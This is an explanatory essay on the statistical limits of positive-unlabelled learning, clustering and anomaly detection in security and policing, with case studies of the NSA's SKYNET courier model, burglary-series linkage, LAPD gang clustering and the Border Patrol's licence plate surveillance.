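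A large pool of pseudo-labels can also outweigh the true labels of a small group. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes conditions in which a model fits the erroneous pseudo-labels, and trusted labels from a minority have almost no effect. Under those conditions, a police force would not prevent the errors by collecting good labels for such a group.

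### Learning when every known case is positive

Intelligence services have been interested for some time in positive-unlabelled learning, which works without confirmed examples of outsiders. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote the *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (2011) for mathematicians working with the agency. The book raises the question of how useful semi-supervised learning is and lists "positive-only learning" among its research topics. Copies went to research offices at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

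A developer who has known positives but no known negatives can treat every unlabelled case as negative and train an ordinary supervised model. Bekker and Davis call this assumption naive but note that people often use it. In a two-step approach, developers first pick out the unlabelled cases least like the known positives, then train a model using those cases as negatives alongside the known positives. One version hides some known positives among the unlabelled cases as "spies" and uses their scores to help choose the negatives, but it needs enough known positives to spare a few.

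Treating unlabelled cases as negative sounds like a plain mistake, but Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed when it works. A person gets a label only by being positive and also being found by the service. For a person with features x, therefore:

p(labelled | x) = p(positive | x) × p(labelled | positive, x)

Suppose the service finds every positive with the same probability c, whatever their features. The last factor is then c, and the relation becomes:

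p(labelled | x) = c × p(positive | x)

A model trained to separate known couriers from everyone else estimates the probability that a person is on the service's list of known couriers. Dividing by c, the share of couriers the service knows, gives the probability that the person is a courier. If the service knows one courier in five, people whose features give them a 4% chance of being on the list have a 20% chance of being couriers. Because c is the same for everybody, the model ranks people correctly even if nobody knows c.

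In an artificial example, Elkan and Noto created 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled a fifth of the positives. From 20 labelled points they estimated c, the fraction of positives that are labelled, at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. They also set up a test with 2,453 protein records known to be positive and 4,906 unlabelled ones. Background knowledge suggested that perhaps 10% of the unlabelled records were positive. The researchers had checked them by hand and found 348, or 7%. A security service would need to do similar checks to test its own model, and investigating that many people is much harder than reading protein records.

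### Known suspects are not a random sample

The relation requires the known positives to be a random sample of all positives, which they almost never are in security work. Police find the couriers who travel a lot, use a phone that was already being monitored, or have a cousin who is an informer. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, write that most positive-unlabelled data have this kind of selection bias, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Bekker and Davis give a medical example, in which a sick person's chance of being diagnosed depends on how bad their symptoms are and on their social and economic position.

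Suppose 200 couriers work in a city. The service has found 40% of the 100 who travel constantly and 2% of the 100 who meet people near home.

| Habit | Phones with this habit | Couriers | Known couriers | True chance of being a courier | Chance of being on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant travel | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10% | 4% |
| Meetings near home | 500 | 100 | 2 | 20% | 0.4% |

A model trained on the known couriers scores travellers ten times as high as people who stay near home, although travellers are only half as likely as those people to be couriers. Testing the model on known couriers held back from training would not expose the error. A system that flagged only travellers would catch 40 of the 42 known couriers, an apparent hit rate of 95%, but only 100 of all 200 couriers. Any system that ranks a population by resemblance to known members can make this error, including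 Israel's Lavender as reporters have described it.

Bekker and Davis show that selection does not change the ranking if positives whose features mark them out more clearly are also more likely to be known. That is plausible for some diseases, but it is not true in the table, where the service found more of the couriers who were harder to tell from other people. The service could correct for this if it knew its chance of finding each kind of courier, but to work that out it would need to know about the couriers it has missed. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for possible bias improved their models even when they did not know how the labels had arisen. Still, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either have to estimate each positive's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about it, and the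 paper's own method replaces these with another assumption.

### Why the data do not reveal the base rate

Even a random sample of couriers would not reveal the base rate, the share of all phones that belong to couriers. Suppose 1,000 of a million phones show a certain travel pattern, and the service knows of 50 couriers, all in that group. If all 1,000 phones belong to couriers, the service has found 5% of them; if only 100 do, it has found half. Its records would be the same in both cases, but flagging the whole group would give a precision of 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

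Bekker and Davis make the general point that either a low base rate or a low chance of being found can explain why most people have no label. Estimating the base rate requires a further assumption, for example that couriers never behave like other people, or that at least one pattern of behaviour is unique to couriers.

Elkan and Noto estimate c, and from it the base rate, by averaging the model's scores over known positives. In the example, every phone in the group scores 5%, so the estimate of c is 5%, which implies that all 1,000 phones belong to couriers. The derivation assumes that everyone who shares a known courier's features is a courier. The formula therefore counts journalists who travel like couriers as couriers, which makes the estimated base rate too high. It also requires the known couriers and the unlabelled people to come from one sample. Elkan and Noto note that the base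 rate is provably impossible to identify when they come from separate samples, as when an agency takes its couriers from a case file and its unlabelled phones from a telephone company.

If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, developers can hold some back and estimate the hit rate, but they cannot estimate precision without an estimate of the base rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that researchers had often avoided this difficulty by tuning their algorithms on data that included known negatives, which by definition are unavailable in positive-unlabeled learning. In their own comparison, no algorithm was best in every test, and some early, simple ones did well.

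Wang and colleagues recommend two substitutes. One can rank models by accuracy using only known positives and unlabelled cases, but it requires the base rate:

proxy accuracy = 2 × base rate × hit rate + share of the population not flagged

The result equals true accuracy plus the base rate, so the model with the highest value is also the most accurate. The other substitute is the chance that a known positive scores higher than a random unlabelled case. It needs no base rate and can show which of two models ranks people better. A commander cannot work out from either measure how many of the flagged people are couriers, unless someone supplies the base rate from elsewhere.

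### The NSA's search for couriers

The NSA tried a search of this kind on Pakistan's mobile phone network. In the slide presentation *SKYNET* (2012), dated 5 June, the agency asked whether analysts could start from a handful of phones used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and find others that "behave similarly". Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

The team scored about 55 million selectors, the agency's word for identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and never left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The model used 80 features of travel, social contacts and daily routine. The aim was to find different people who used phones in the same way as known suspects, so the team deliberately did not trace the suspects' calls. Another 2012 presentation, which The Intercept also describes, lists behaviours of interest such as frequently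 swapping SIM cards or handsets, receiving calls without making any, and taking overnight trips.

The team had seven known positives, each a phone number paired with a SIM card identity. It held out each pair in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly the model scored the held-out pair. For comparison, it used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target.

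One method averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every phone by its closeness to that average, or centroid. The other was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each apply a series of tests to a phone's features and whose results are combined by vote. To find more training examples, the team also searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and an office code, extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

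The table gives the false alarm rate at the threshold where each method missed half of the held-out couriers. The third column shows how many false alarms that rate would produce among 55 million selectors. The last two columns count selectors that the NSA already had under surveillance.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million | Under surveillance in top 500 | Under surveillance in top 100 |
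|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11 million | – | – |
| Centroid, outgoing features only | 43% | about 24 million | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

The random forest was much better than the centroid, but its precision depends on how many couriers there were. If 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, the best version would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, a precision of 1.1%. With 1,000 couriers, precision would be about 10%. The slides don't include an estimate of the share of selectors that belonged to couriers, and it could not have been calculated from the data because the known couriers came from a separate file.

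Assuming that the random selectors were innocent is less of a problem than it seems, because any courier among them who scored highly would count as a false alarm and make the system look worse than it is. At a rate of 0.18%, 180 of the 100,000 selectors were false alarms, so a few hidden couriers would barely change the figure, but at 0.008% there were only eight, and a few could change it a lot. Because eight is such a small count, chance alone could also put the true number of false alarms among 55 million anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

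The miss rate is much less certain. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 51 percentage points for seven test cases, so a measured hit rate of 50% rules out almost no possible true rate. A more exact calculation gives a range from roughly 10% to 90%. Even that range assumes seven independent couriers chosen at random from all couriers, but these were the ones the NSA had found. The presentation counts pairs of numbers and does not specify how many people used them. If one courier had two of the phones, the model could have learned that person's habits from one and recognised them in the other.

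The team also compared several methods and sets of features on the same seven cases, which makes the best result look better than it would on new cases. Couriers were harder to tell apart from other local people than from phone users in general. Earlier experiments had produced equal error rates of 10–20% (the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally common), but performance was much worse when the team compared the couriers only with selectors that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners.

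Some of the extra phone numbers used for training may also have been mislabelled, since a number in a report about couriers may belong to a courier's brother or to a shop. The team kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, so it selected its new positives partly by the behaviour that the model was supposed to discover. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, but mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top the held-out couriers came, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

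### What agreement with earlier suspicion can show

Of the top 500 selectors, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The overlap is far too large to be luck, so the model had learned something about the people who interest the NSA, but this does not show that they were couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included supposed al-Qaeda and Taliban affiliates, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

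Agreement of this kind can also reinforce itself. If the agency then watched the other 479, a repeat of the check would find all 500 under surveillance, and the apparent success rate would rise from 4% to 100% without anyone confirming a single courier. This is the same error as in self-training, except that analysts' decisions replace the retraining step. Investigating a random sample of the 479 would have tested precision, provided the investigators could identify couriers by some means other than travel patterns.

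One slide shows how hard it is to judge even a single result. The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to meet militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

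As The Intercept points out, Zaidan already had a number in a US database of terrorism suspects, so he was probably under suspicion before the model scored him. The presentation contains no evidence for the designation. An analyst who trusted the designation would count Zaidan as a success for the model, while one who believed his denial would count him as a false alarm. In either case, the model had found a phone that moved like couriers' phones, as it was designed to do.

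### The dispute over SKYNET

In February 2016 Ars Technica published an examination of the slides, relying on Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball's best-known criticism was that if the NSA used the same records to train and test its model, its assessment was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the system did not appear to have been given any new data.

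The slides contradict that for the couriers. They state that the team held each pair out before trying to find it, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* described this procedure correctly. The slides do not specify whether the team trained and tested on different selectors from the 100,000 random ones. A random forest can partly memorise its training cases, so if the two sets overlapped, the reported false alarm rates would be too low.

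Ball's other objections don't depend on this. He told Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists on whom to train and test a model. He wrote to SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. These criticisms hold up well, because seven cases are too few to measure a hit rate, and holding them out one at a time cannot make them representative of couriers nobody has found.

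The replies mostly concerned what the NSA did with the scores. They disputed only the conclusion that the errors killed people, not the statistical criticism. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had been used as a basis for targeting. The article considered it unlikely that such programs selected targets alone, and more likely that they were one of several sources for analysts and commanders. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that human analysts probably made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". He shared Ball's worry that so few training cases could make the results look too good.

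Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated Ars Technica's suggestion that many of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes since 2004 may have been innocent. The SKYNET slides cannot support such an estimate. They date from 2012, eight years into that period, describe their results as preliminary, and do not show that any score led to a strike. Popular Science observed that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat, and that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had since refined or dropped the program.

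The way such scores enter decisions is still a concern. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, though he was not speaking about SKYNET in particular. Just Security argues that an uncertain score can do harm even if it does not select anyone by itself, because uncertainty enters at several stages and analysts may come to rely on the data where they have few sources on the ground. How much weight analysts gave to SKYNET is unknown. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used information on the people the program identified.

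## Clustering: why the data do not settle which groups exist

An agency that knows of no couriers can still group its records by clustering. K-means, one of the most common methods, is simple enough to run by hand.

### k-means on the eight drivers

The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. Each group has a centre, the average of its members' features, and k-means looks for the division of the cases with the smallest total spread:

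total spread = Σ (distance from case i to the centre of its group)², summed over all cases

A computer cannot try every possible division of a large file, so the program picks k starting centres, often at random. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps. Neither step can increase the total spread, so the division eventually stops changing.

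Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are drivers A and E. H makes four trips a month and stays 14 hours on average. With stays measured in hours, H is 34 units from A and 12 from E, so H joins E, along with F and G. B, C and D join A. The centre of A's group moves to 1.5 trips and 42 hours, and the centre of E's group moves to 7.25 trips and 5.75 hours. H is still much closer to the second centre and no driver changes groups, so the program stops.

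If the service measures stays in days, H's stay becomes 0.58, A's becomes 2 and E's becomes 0.125. H is now 3.3 units from A and 4.0 from E, so H joins the group with A, B, C and D. The program again stops after one round.

| Stays recorded in | Total spread with H among A–D | Total spread with H among E–G | H's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 715.9 | 188.5 | E, F, G |
| Days | 7.9 | 16.1 | A, B, C, D |

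H moves to a different group only because the unit for stay has changed. Differences in stay are much larger than differences in trips when stay is measured in hours, but they almost disappear when it is measured in days. H switches groups when one trip counts as much as about 7.7 hours of stay.

Analysts often remove the units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. For these drivers, a difference of one trip then counts as much as a difference of 5.8 hours, which puts H in a group with E, F and G. This is also a choice of weights, because it gives typical variation in trips the same importance as typical variation in stays. Both amounts of variation depend on which other drivers are in the file.

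The result also depends on the number of groups, k, and the starting centres. With stays measured in hours, three groups and starting centres at A, E and H, the program puts H in a group of its own, with a total spread of 83.7. If it starts from A, D and E instead, it splits the long-stay drivers into two pairs, puts H with E, F and G, and stops improving at a total spread of 124.5. An analyst can guard against this by trying many sets of starting centres and keeping the result with the lowest total spread. Choosing the lowest spread does not work for selecting k, because the lowest achievable spread never rises as k increases and reaches zero when every driver is a separate group.

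### Kleinberg's theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) sets out three simple properties that one might want from any method that turns distances into groups.

Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, as when a map is converted from miles to kilometres. k-means does not violate this in the driver example, because changing hours to days alters only one feature and so shrinks some distances more than others. Richness means that the method can return any division of the cases, given suitable distances. Consistency means that the method still returns the same groups if cases in the same group move closer together and cases in different groups move further apart.

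Kleinberg proved that no method has all three properties. If a method did, richness would mean that some set of distances makes it put all eight drivers in one group, and some other set makes it return two groups. Dividing all the distances in the second set by a large enough number makes each one smaller than the corresponding distance in the first set. By scale-invariance, the method must still return two groups. But moving the drivers in the first set's single group closer together could produce the same small distances, so by consistency the method must return one group, which is a contradiction.

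*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that forbidding a single group that contains everything does not resolve the conflict. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) reports that a version of the theorem also holds for dividing networks into communities.

Most replies concentrate on consistency or on the form of the output. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David attribute the impossibility largely to how Kleinberg framed the problem. In their six-group example, changes that consistency permits make a division into three look better than the original six. They therefore restate the properties for a score of grouping quality. The changes that consistency permits must not lower the original grouping's score, but another grouping may now score higher. The restated properties are compatible,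 and several quite different scores satisfy them.

Zadeh and Ben-David (2012), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, let the user fix the number of groups, k. The proof then fails, because it needs a method that returns one group in some cases and two in others. More than one method then has all three properties, including single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other until k groups remain. To single it out, Zadeh and Ben-David have to add further properties, at least one of which they would not expect every clustering method to have. Single linkage also moves H from one group to the other when time is measured in days instead of hours.

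The most recent reply changes the output to a hierarchy, in which small groups sit inside larger ones. If moving drivers closer together reveals two groups within one, a hierarchy can contain all three. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that versions of Kleinberg's properties are compatible for hierarchies, but that infinitely many methods satisfy them. Any finite selection of these methods agrees on groups that are sufficiently well separated. That gives an overseer some reassurance, but it offers little to a driver like H, who falls between two groups.

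The theorem is thus less of an obstacle in practice than its name suggests, since analysts usually specify a number of groups or a threshold anyway. However, none of these replies provides a way to determine the correct groups from the distances alone. The user has to supply further input or choose among several acceptable methods.

### Hidden factors

Some unsupervised methods are used to find the separate factors that produced the data. Suppose drivers' habits depend on two unrelated factors, family ties and business across the border, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. An analyst could replace these factors with their sum and their difference, which, after rescaling, are also unrelated and follow bell curves. A model based on the new pair would fit the border records exactly as well, so the analyst could never tell which pair produced the records, even by collecting more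 of them.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, infinitely many other sets of factors produce the same distribution of data. Each factor in these other sets mixes all the original ones. Unlabelled data alone are therefore not enough to identify the true factors.

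They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of images whose true factors they knew. The settings and the random numbers used to start training mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to tell which ones without labels.

Locatello and colleagues note that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a designer can exploit. To do so, the designer has to make assumptions about both the model and the data, and later work has tried several. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that pairs of related observations can be enough under weak additional assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes methods that use an additional observed variable that affects the hidden factors.

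Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) use neither labels nor extra variables in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Roughly, they assume that each factor changes the observations in its own direction, at right angles to the effects of the others, and that every combination of factor values is possible. In their example, the position of a ball on a field can be described by its distance along each side of the field, or by its distance and angle from one point. Their assumptions favour the first description because every combination of the two distances lies on the field, though a radar operator might still prefer the second.

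Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem concerns methods without such assumptions. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a challenge to the claim that the task is impossible. Their result for independent factors also requires that at most one factor follow a bell curve, so it would not separate family from business in the border example.

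### What designers specify

The designers of a clustering program choose the data, features, distance, method, number of groups and starting points, and once these are fixed, k-means returns the same groups on every run. But the designers do not specify the categories. A supervised system may call the wrong people couriers, but it cannot return a category that nobody listed. In clustering, the categories are themselves the output. (The centre that the NSA calculated in SKYNET was also an average, but the agency had decided in advance whose features to average.)

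The analyst names the groups in a separate step. An analyst who calls E, F, G and H "couriers", instead of describing them as "frequent short-stay drivers", makes H a suspect. That accusation comes entirely from the analyst, because the calculation supports both names equally well.

One can object that the designers' choices are also a specification, of a different kind. Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that what counts as a true cluster depends on context and purpose, and that researchers should state their requirements openly. On this view, a border agency could write down why it chose trips and stays, how many hours one trip should count for, and how large and distinct a group must be before anyone looks at it. It could exclude features such as nationality, and discard any grouping that changes when an analyst slightly changes the weights. Someone outside the agency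 could then repeat the analysis and dispute each choice.

This is a good argument for documentation, but how much documentation can settle depends on what the groups are for. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "constructive" clustering, which divides data for a practical purpose, from "realist" clustering, which aims to discover structure that exists in the world. If a police force wants six compact patrol areas, the clustering is constructive and its written requirements can be complete. Any six areas that meet them will do, and nobody can object that the true areas were different. Searching travel records for smuggling rings is realist. A tight, well-separated group of drivers could meet every written requirement and still consist of commuters to the same factory, so an agency needs evidence from outside those records to establish that a group is a ring.

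### Linking burglaries into series

When police try to work out which crimes the same offender committed, they are looking for groups that really exist. They also have some evidence beyond the data being clustered, because they have solved a few of the cases. But City of Cambridge (2013), which introduces a system used by the city's police in Massachusetts, cites national figures that police solve, on average, no more than 13% of residential burglaries.

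In *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, Porter (2014) clustered all 5,994 break-ins that Baltimore County police recorded in 2006. He used solved crimes from the previous five years to learn how strongly a match in place, date, time, type of property or method of entry suggests a common offender. The grouping step used no labels. It started with each crime in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the highest average similarity, until no pair scored above a threshold.

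Porter could check a pair of crimes only if police had solved both. Among the 946 solved crimes, 564 pairs had a common offender and 446,421 did not. The table shows how many pairs of each kind ended up in the same series.

| Threshold | Series found | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs | Pairs nobody could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 373 | 9,888 | 313,370 |
| 3 | 1,076 | 304 | 725 | 21,783 |
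| 5 | 1,578 | 269 | 180 | 5,855 |
| 7 | 821 | 139 | 35 | 1,433 |
| 9 | 133 | 41 | 2 | 212 |

The data do not determine how many burglary series there were in 2006. At Porter's preferred threshold of 7, 80% of the pairs he could check were correct, but the program found only a quarter of the true pairs. Because he chose that threshold by its performance on the same 2006 crimes, the result probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. The merging rule also had a large effect. At a threshold of 6, average similarity produced 78 wrong pairs, while single linkage produced 14,701.

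At a threshold of 7, 89% of the pairs in the program's series included an unsolved crime, so the 80% figure applies to them only if solved and unsolved crimes are alike. But Porter suggests that some offenders may be both harder to link and harder to catch. Officers may also have attributed some crimes to an arrested burglar because those crimes resembled the burglar's others, which would make similarity look like better evidence than it is.

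The Cambridge system, Series Finder, relies more heavily on labels. In *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime*, Wang, Rudin and colleagues rejected ordinary clustering because it applies one measure of distance to every group, while one burglar may be consistent about the time of day and another about the type of building. Most break-ins in their database also belonged to no known series. Series Finder starts from a few crimes that analysts believe are connected and adds similar ones, weighting each feature to suit that series. The researchers had 4,855 break-ins and 51 series that analysts had assembled by hand. They trained the system on two thirds of the series and tested it on the rest.

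Analysts then reviewed the system's results for nine series. Of the 67 crimes it had added, they accepted 61, including nine that they had not previously connected to the series. They also agreed that eight crimes in their original series did not belong there, but thought the system had wrongly left out three others. This shows that the system could help analysts, but the review measured their agreement with it and did not use DNA or confessions to establish who had committed the crimes.

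In one of the nine series, from 2004, the police had included a break-in with a Black male suspect. Series Finder left it out, and the analysts agreed. The only remaining suspect description was of a white man, so removing that break-in from the series also changed whom the police would look for.

British researchers have moved further from clustering. In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) call crime linkage a clustering problem but turn it into a supervised one, in which a model classifies each pair of cases as linked or unlinked. They trained and tested models on 61 solved romance frauds, then applied the chosen model to 300 unsolved cases to group victims who might share an offender. They also compared methods against a policing covenant that calls for documented algorithms and testing by outsiders, which is consistent with the argument for treating design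 choices as a specification.

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the UK's National Crime Agency that takes one sexual offence and ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. The tool produces no groups, and the analyst decides which offences, if any, form a series.

### Finding gangs in police stop records

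van Gennip, Hu and colleagues (2012), in *Geosocial Graph-Based Community Detection*, applied clustering to 748 people whom Los Angeles police had identified as members of 31 gangs. The records came from cards that officers fill in when they stop someone, usually without any crime being involved. The researchers calculated the similarity of two people from where police had stopped them and whether police had ever seen them together. They then asked for 31 groups, so the police labels had already determined k.

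To check the result, they labelled everyone in a group with its most common gang and compared these labels with those of the police. About 55% matched. Using location alone gave much the same figure, and using contacts alone gave about 25%. A second method, which determines the number of groups itself, worked best with about 18 groups.

The researchers offer two explanations for the mismatch. The contact records were thin, and 315 of the 748 people had no recorded contact with anyone else in the data. Gang boundaries may also be less sharp than police labels imply, since members are also relatives, colleagues and teammates of people in other gangs. One large mixed group lay around a housing project where several gangs claimed territory. Comparing the groups with the police labels cannot show whether thin records led the program to put people in the wrong groups or whether some of the labels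 poorly describe whom people actually associate with.

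## Anomaly detection: from unusual behaviour to police stops

Driver H, who makes four trips a month and stays 14 hours on average, falls between the two groups of border drivers. Clustering has to place H in a group, but anomaly detection scores how unusual each driver is, and people then investigate the drivers with the highest scores. Agencies can use such a program even if they cannot describe what they are looking for, because the designers only have to define what counts as unusual.

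### Distance, density and random cuts

A simple anomaly score is the distance from a case to the nearest other case. The table gives this score for the eight drivers, first with stays measured in hours and then in days.

| Driver | Score with stays in hours | Score with stays in days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| C | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| D | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| F | 1.4 | 1.0 |
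| G | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| H | 10.8 | 2.2 |

H has the highest score in both columns, so this result is more robust than H's place in the clusters. The rest of the ranking depends on the unit used for stays. F ranks sixth in hours and second in days.

The data contain nothing about crime. H scores 10.8 because no other driver makes about four trips and stays about 14 hours, but H might be visiting a parent in hospital. If the true couriers are E, F and G, as in the earlier example, then when stays are measured in hours, the score ranks all five innocent drivers above all three couriers. Couriers who work for the same ring and keep the same habits score low because they are close to each other in the data.

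An outlier gets a low score under this method if even one other driver has similar habits. If H's brother had identical habits, the distance from H to the nearest driver would fall from 10.8 to zero. Analysts can guard against this by measuring the distance to the second or the fifth nearest neighbour. With the second nearest, H would still score 10.8, but three drivers with identical habits would each score zero. Somebody has to decide how large a group may be before its members count as normal.

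Distance scores also treat crowded and sparse regions alike. Suppose a ninth driver makes 12 trips a month and stays 3 hours. The nearest driver is F, 3.2 units away, so the ninth driver scores lower than A, B, C and D. But the short-stay drivers are close together, so a gap of 3.2 is large among them. Density-based methods account for this by comparing a case's surroundings with those of its neighbours. In a simple version, the program divides the ninth driver's distance to F by F's distance to its own nearest neighbour, which gives 3.2 / 1.4 = 2.2. The ninth driver now ranks second, behind H at 10.8 and ahead of A, B, C and D at 1. The best-known method of this type, the local outlier factor, averages over several neighbours to make the score less erratic.

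An isolation forest uses decision trees instead of distances. For each tree, the program picks a feature at random, cuts the cases in two at a random point within that feature's range, and repeats this on each part until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after few cuts, and the program averages the number of cuts over many trees. For the eight drivers, two cuts are enough to isolate H in 53% of trees and F in 42%, but no other driver in more than 25%. F is easy to isolate because it has the most trips and the shortest stay. Changing hours to days makes no difference here, because the chance that a random cut falls in a given gap doesn't depend on the unit.

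All three methods rank H first in the original data, but they don't all rank the same driver second. An analyst could check all eight drivers in the table, but an agency with millions of vehicles will look only at the top of the list. The choice of method therefore affects which drivers the agency looks at.

### What a threshold settles

With the distance score in hours, a threshold of 5 flags only H. A threshold of 4 adds A, B, C and D, and a threshold of 1.2 adds F. The designers can work this out without knowing whether anyone is a courier. The next table shows how the same flags perform under two assumptions about who is a courier.

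| Threshold | Flagged | If E, F and G are the couriers | If H is the only courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | H | Hit rate 0%, false positive rate 20% | Hit rate 100%, false positive rate 0% |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, H | Hit rate 0%, false positive rate 100% | Hit rate 100%, false positive rate 57% |
| 1.2 | A, B, C, D, F, H | Hit rate 33%, false positive rate 100% | Hit rate 100%, false positive rate 71% |

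At a threshold of 5, the system could be useless or perfect, and the records are consistent with either. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate until someone investigates the drivers and labels them.

Agencies often set the threshold by how many flags they can investigate. A service that can look into 1,000 vehicles might flag the most unusual 0.1% of a million. It will get 1,000 flags whether 5,000 of the drivers are smugglers or none are. If it flags every vehicle above a fixed score, the number of flags depends on how much unusual driving there is, so festival traffic would raise it even if there were no more smugglers than usual.

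Suppose officers search all 1,000 flagged vehicles and find drugs in 10, a precision of 1%. Because smugglers are rare, the officers can also estimate the false positive rate quite well: 990 false flags among nearly a million innocent drivers is about 0.1%. To estimate the miss rate, they would also have to search unflagged vehicles. If there are 90 more smugglers among the other 999,000, a random search of 10,000 of those vehicles would find about one smuggler.

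### A military test with planted cases

Testers can make up for the lack of labels by planting cases themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded a project to find insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access to an organisation's computers. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the results. The data covered about 5,500 users at a company, who together performed about 5.5 million actions a day. A separate "red team" inserted records of invented malicious activity, and the researchers tried to find them using more than 100 features.

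Their best methods did well on two measures. The first, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores above a randomly chosen ordinary one, reached 0.979. If an analyst used a detector of that quality to rank all 5,500 users on one day, an average of about 115 ordinary users would still rank above the malicious one.

The second measure, lift, divides the proportion of malicious cases at the top of the list by the proportion in the whole list. Among the 50 highest-scoring user-days (one user's activity on one day), lift reached 65. The precision this implies depends on the base rate. If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious, about three of the top 50 would be malicious, and if one in 100 were, about 32 would be.

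Because the test data included planted cases, the researchers could count how many the detectors found, which is far more informative than a list of unexplained flags. But the results only measure how well the system finds behaviour the red team imagined. A real spy might behave differently, and flagging a real spy already in the data would have counted as a false alarm. A detector could also pick up traces of how the red team inserted the records, much as models that inspect factory goods can flag the right items for the wrong reasons. The researchers built some of the detectors around scenarios of how a malicious insider might act, so those detectors were not purely unsupervised. Policing also combines unusualness with human suspicion, usually without planted cases to test the results.

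### The Border Patrol's licence plate programme

In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country to look for suspicious journeys. They interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of documents. Cameras photograph licence plates, and software turns each photograph into a plate number and a location. An algorithm then flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. Border Patrol agents may pass a flag to local police, who find a reason to stop the car.

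A former official at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told AP that the work on pattern recognition began in southern California about a decade earlier. The agency developed what it calls "patterns of life" from the plate records and used them to identify "abnormal" routes. It also assessed whether drivers were deliberately avoiding checkpoints. Another former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of how agents had always worked, developing hunches about smugglers' vehicles and routes and then finding a legal basis for a stop.

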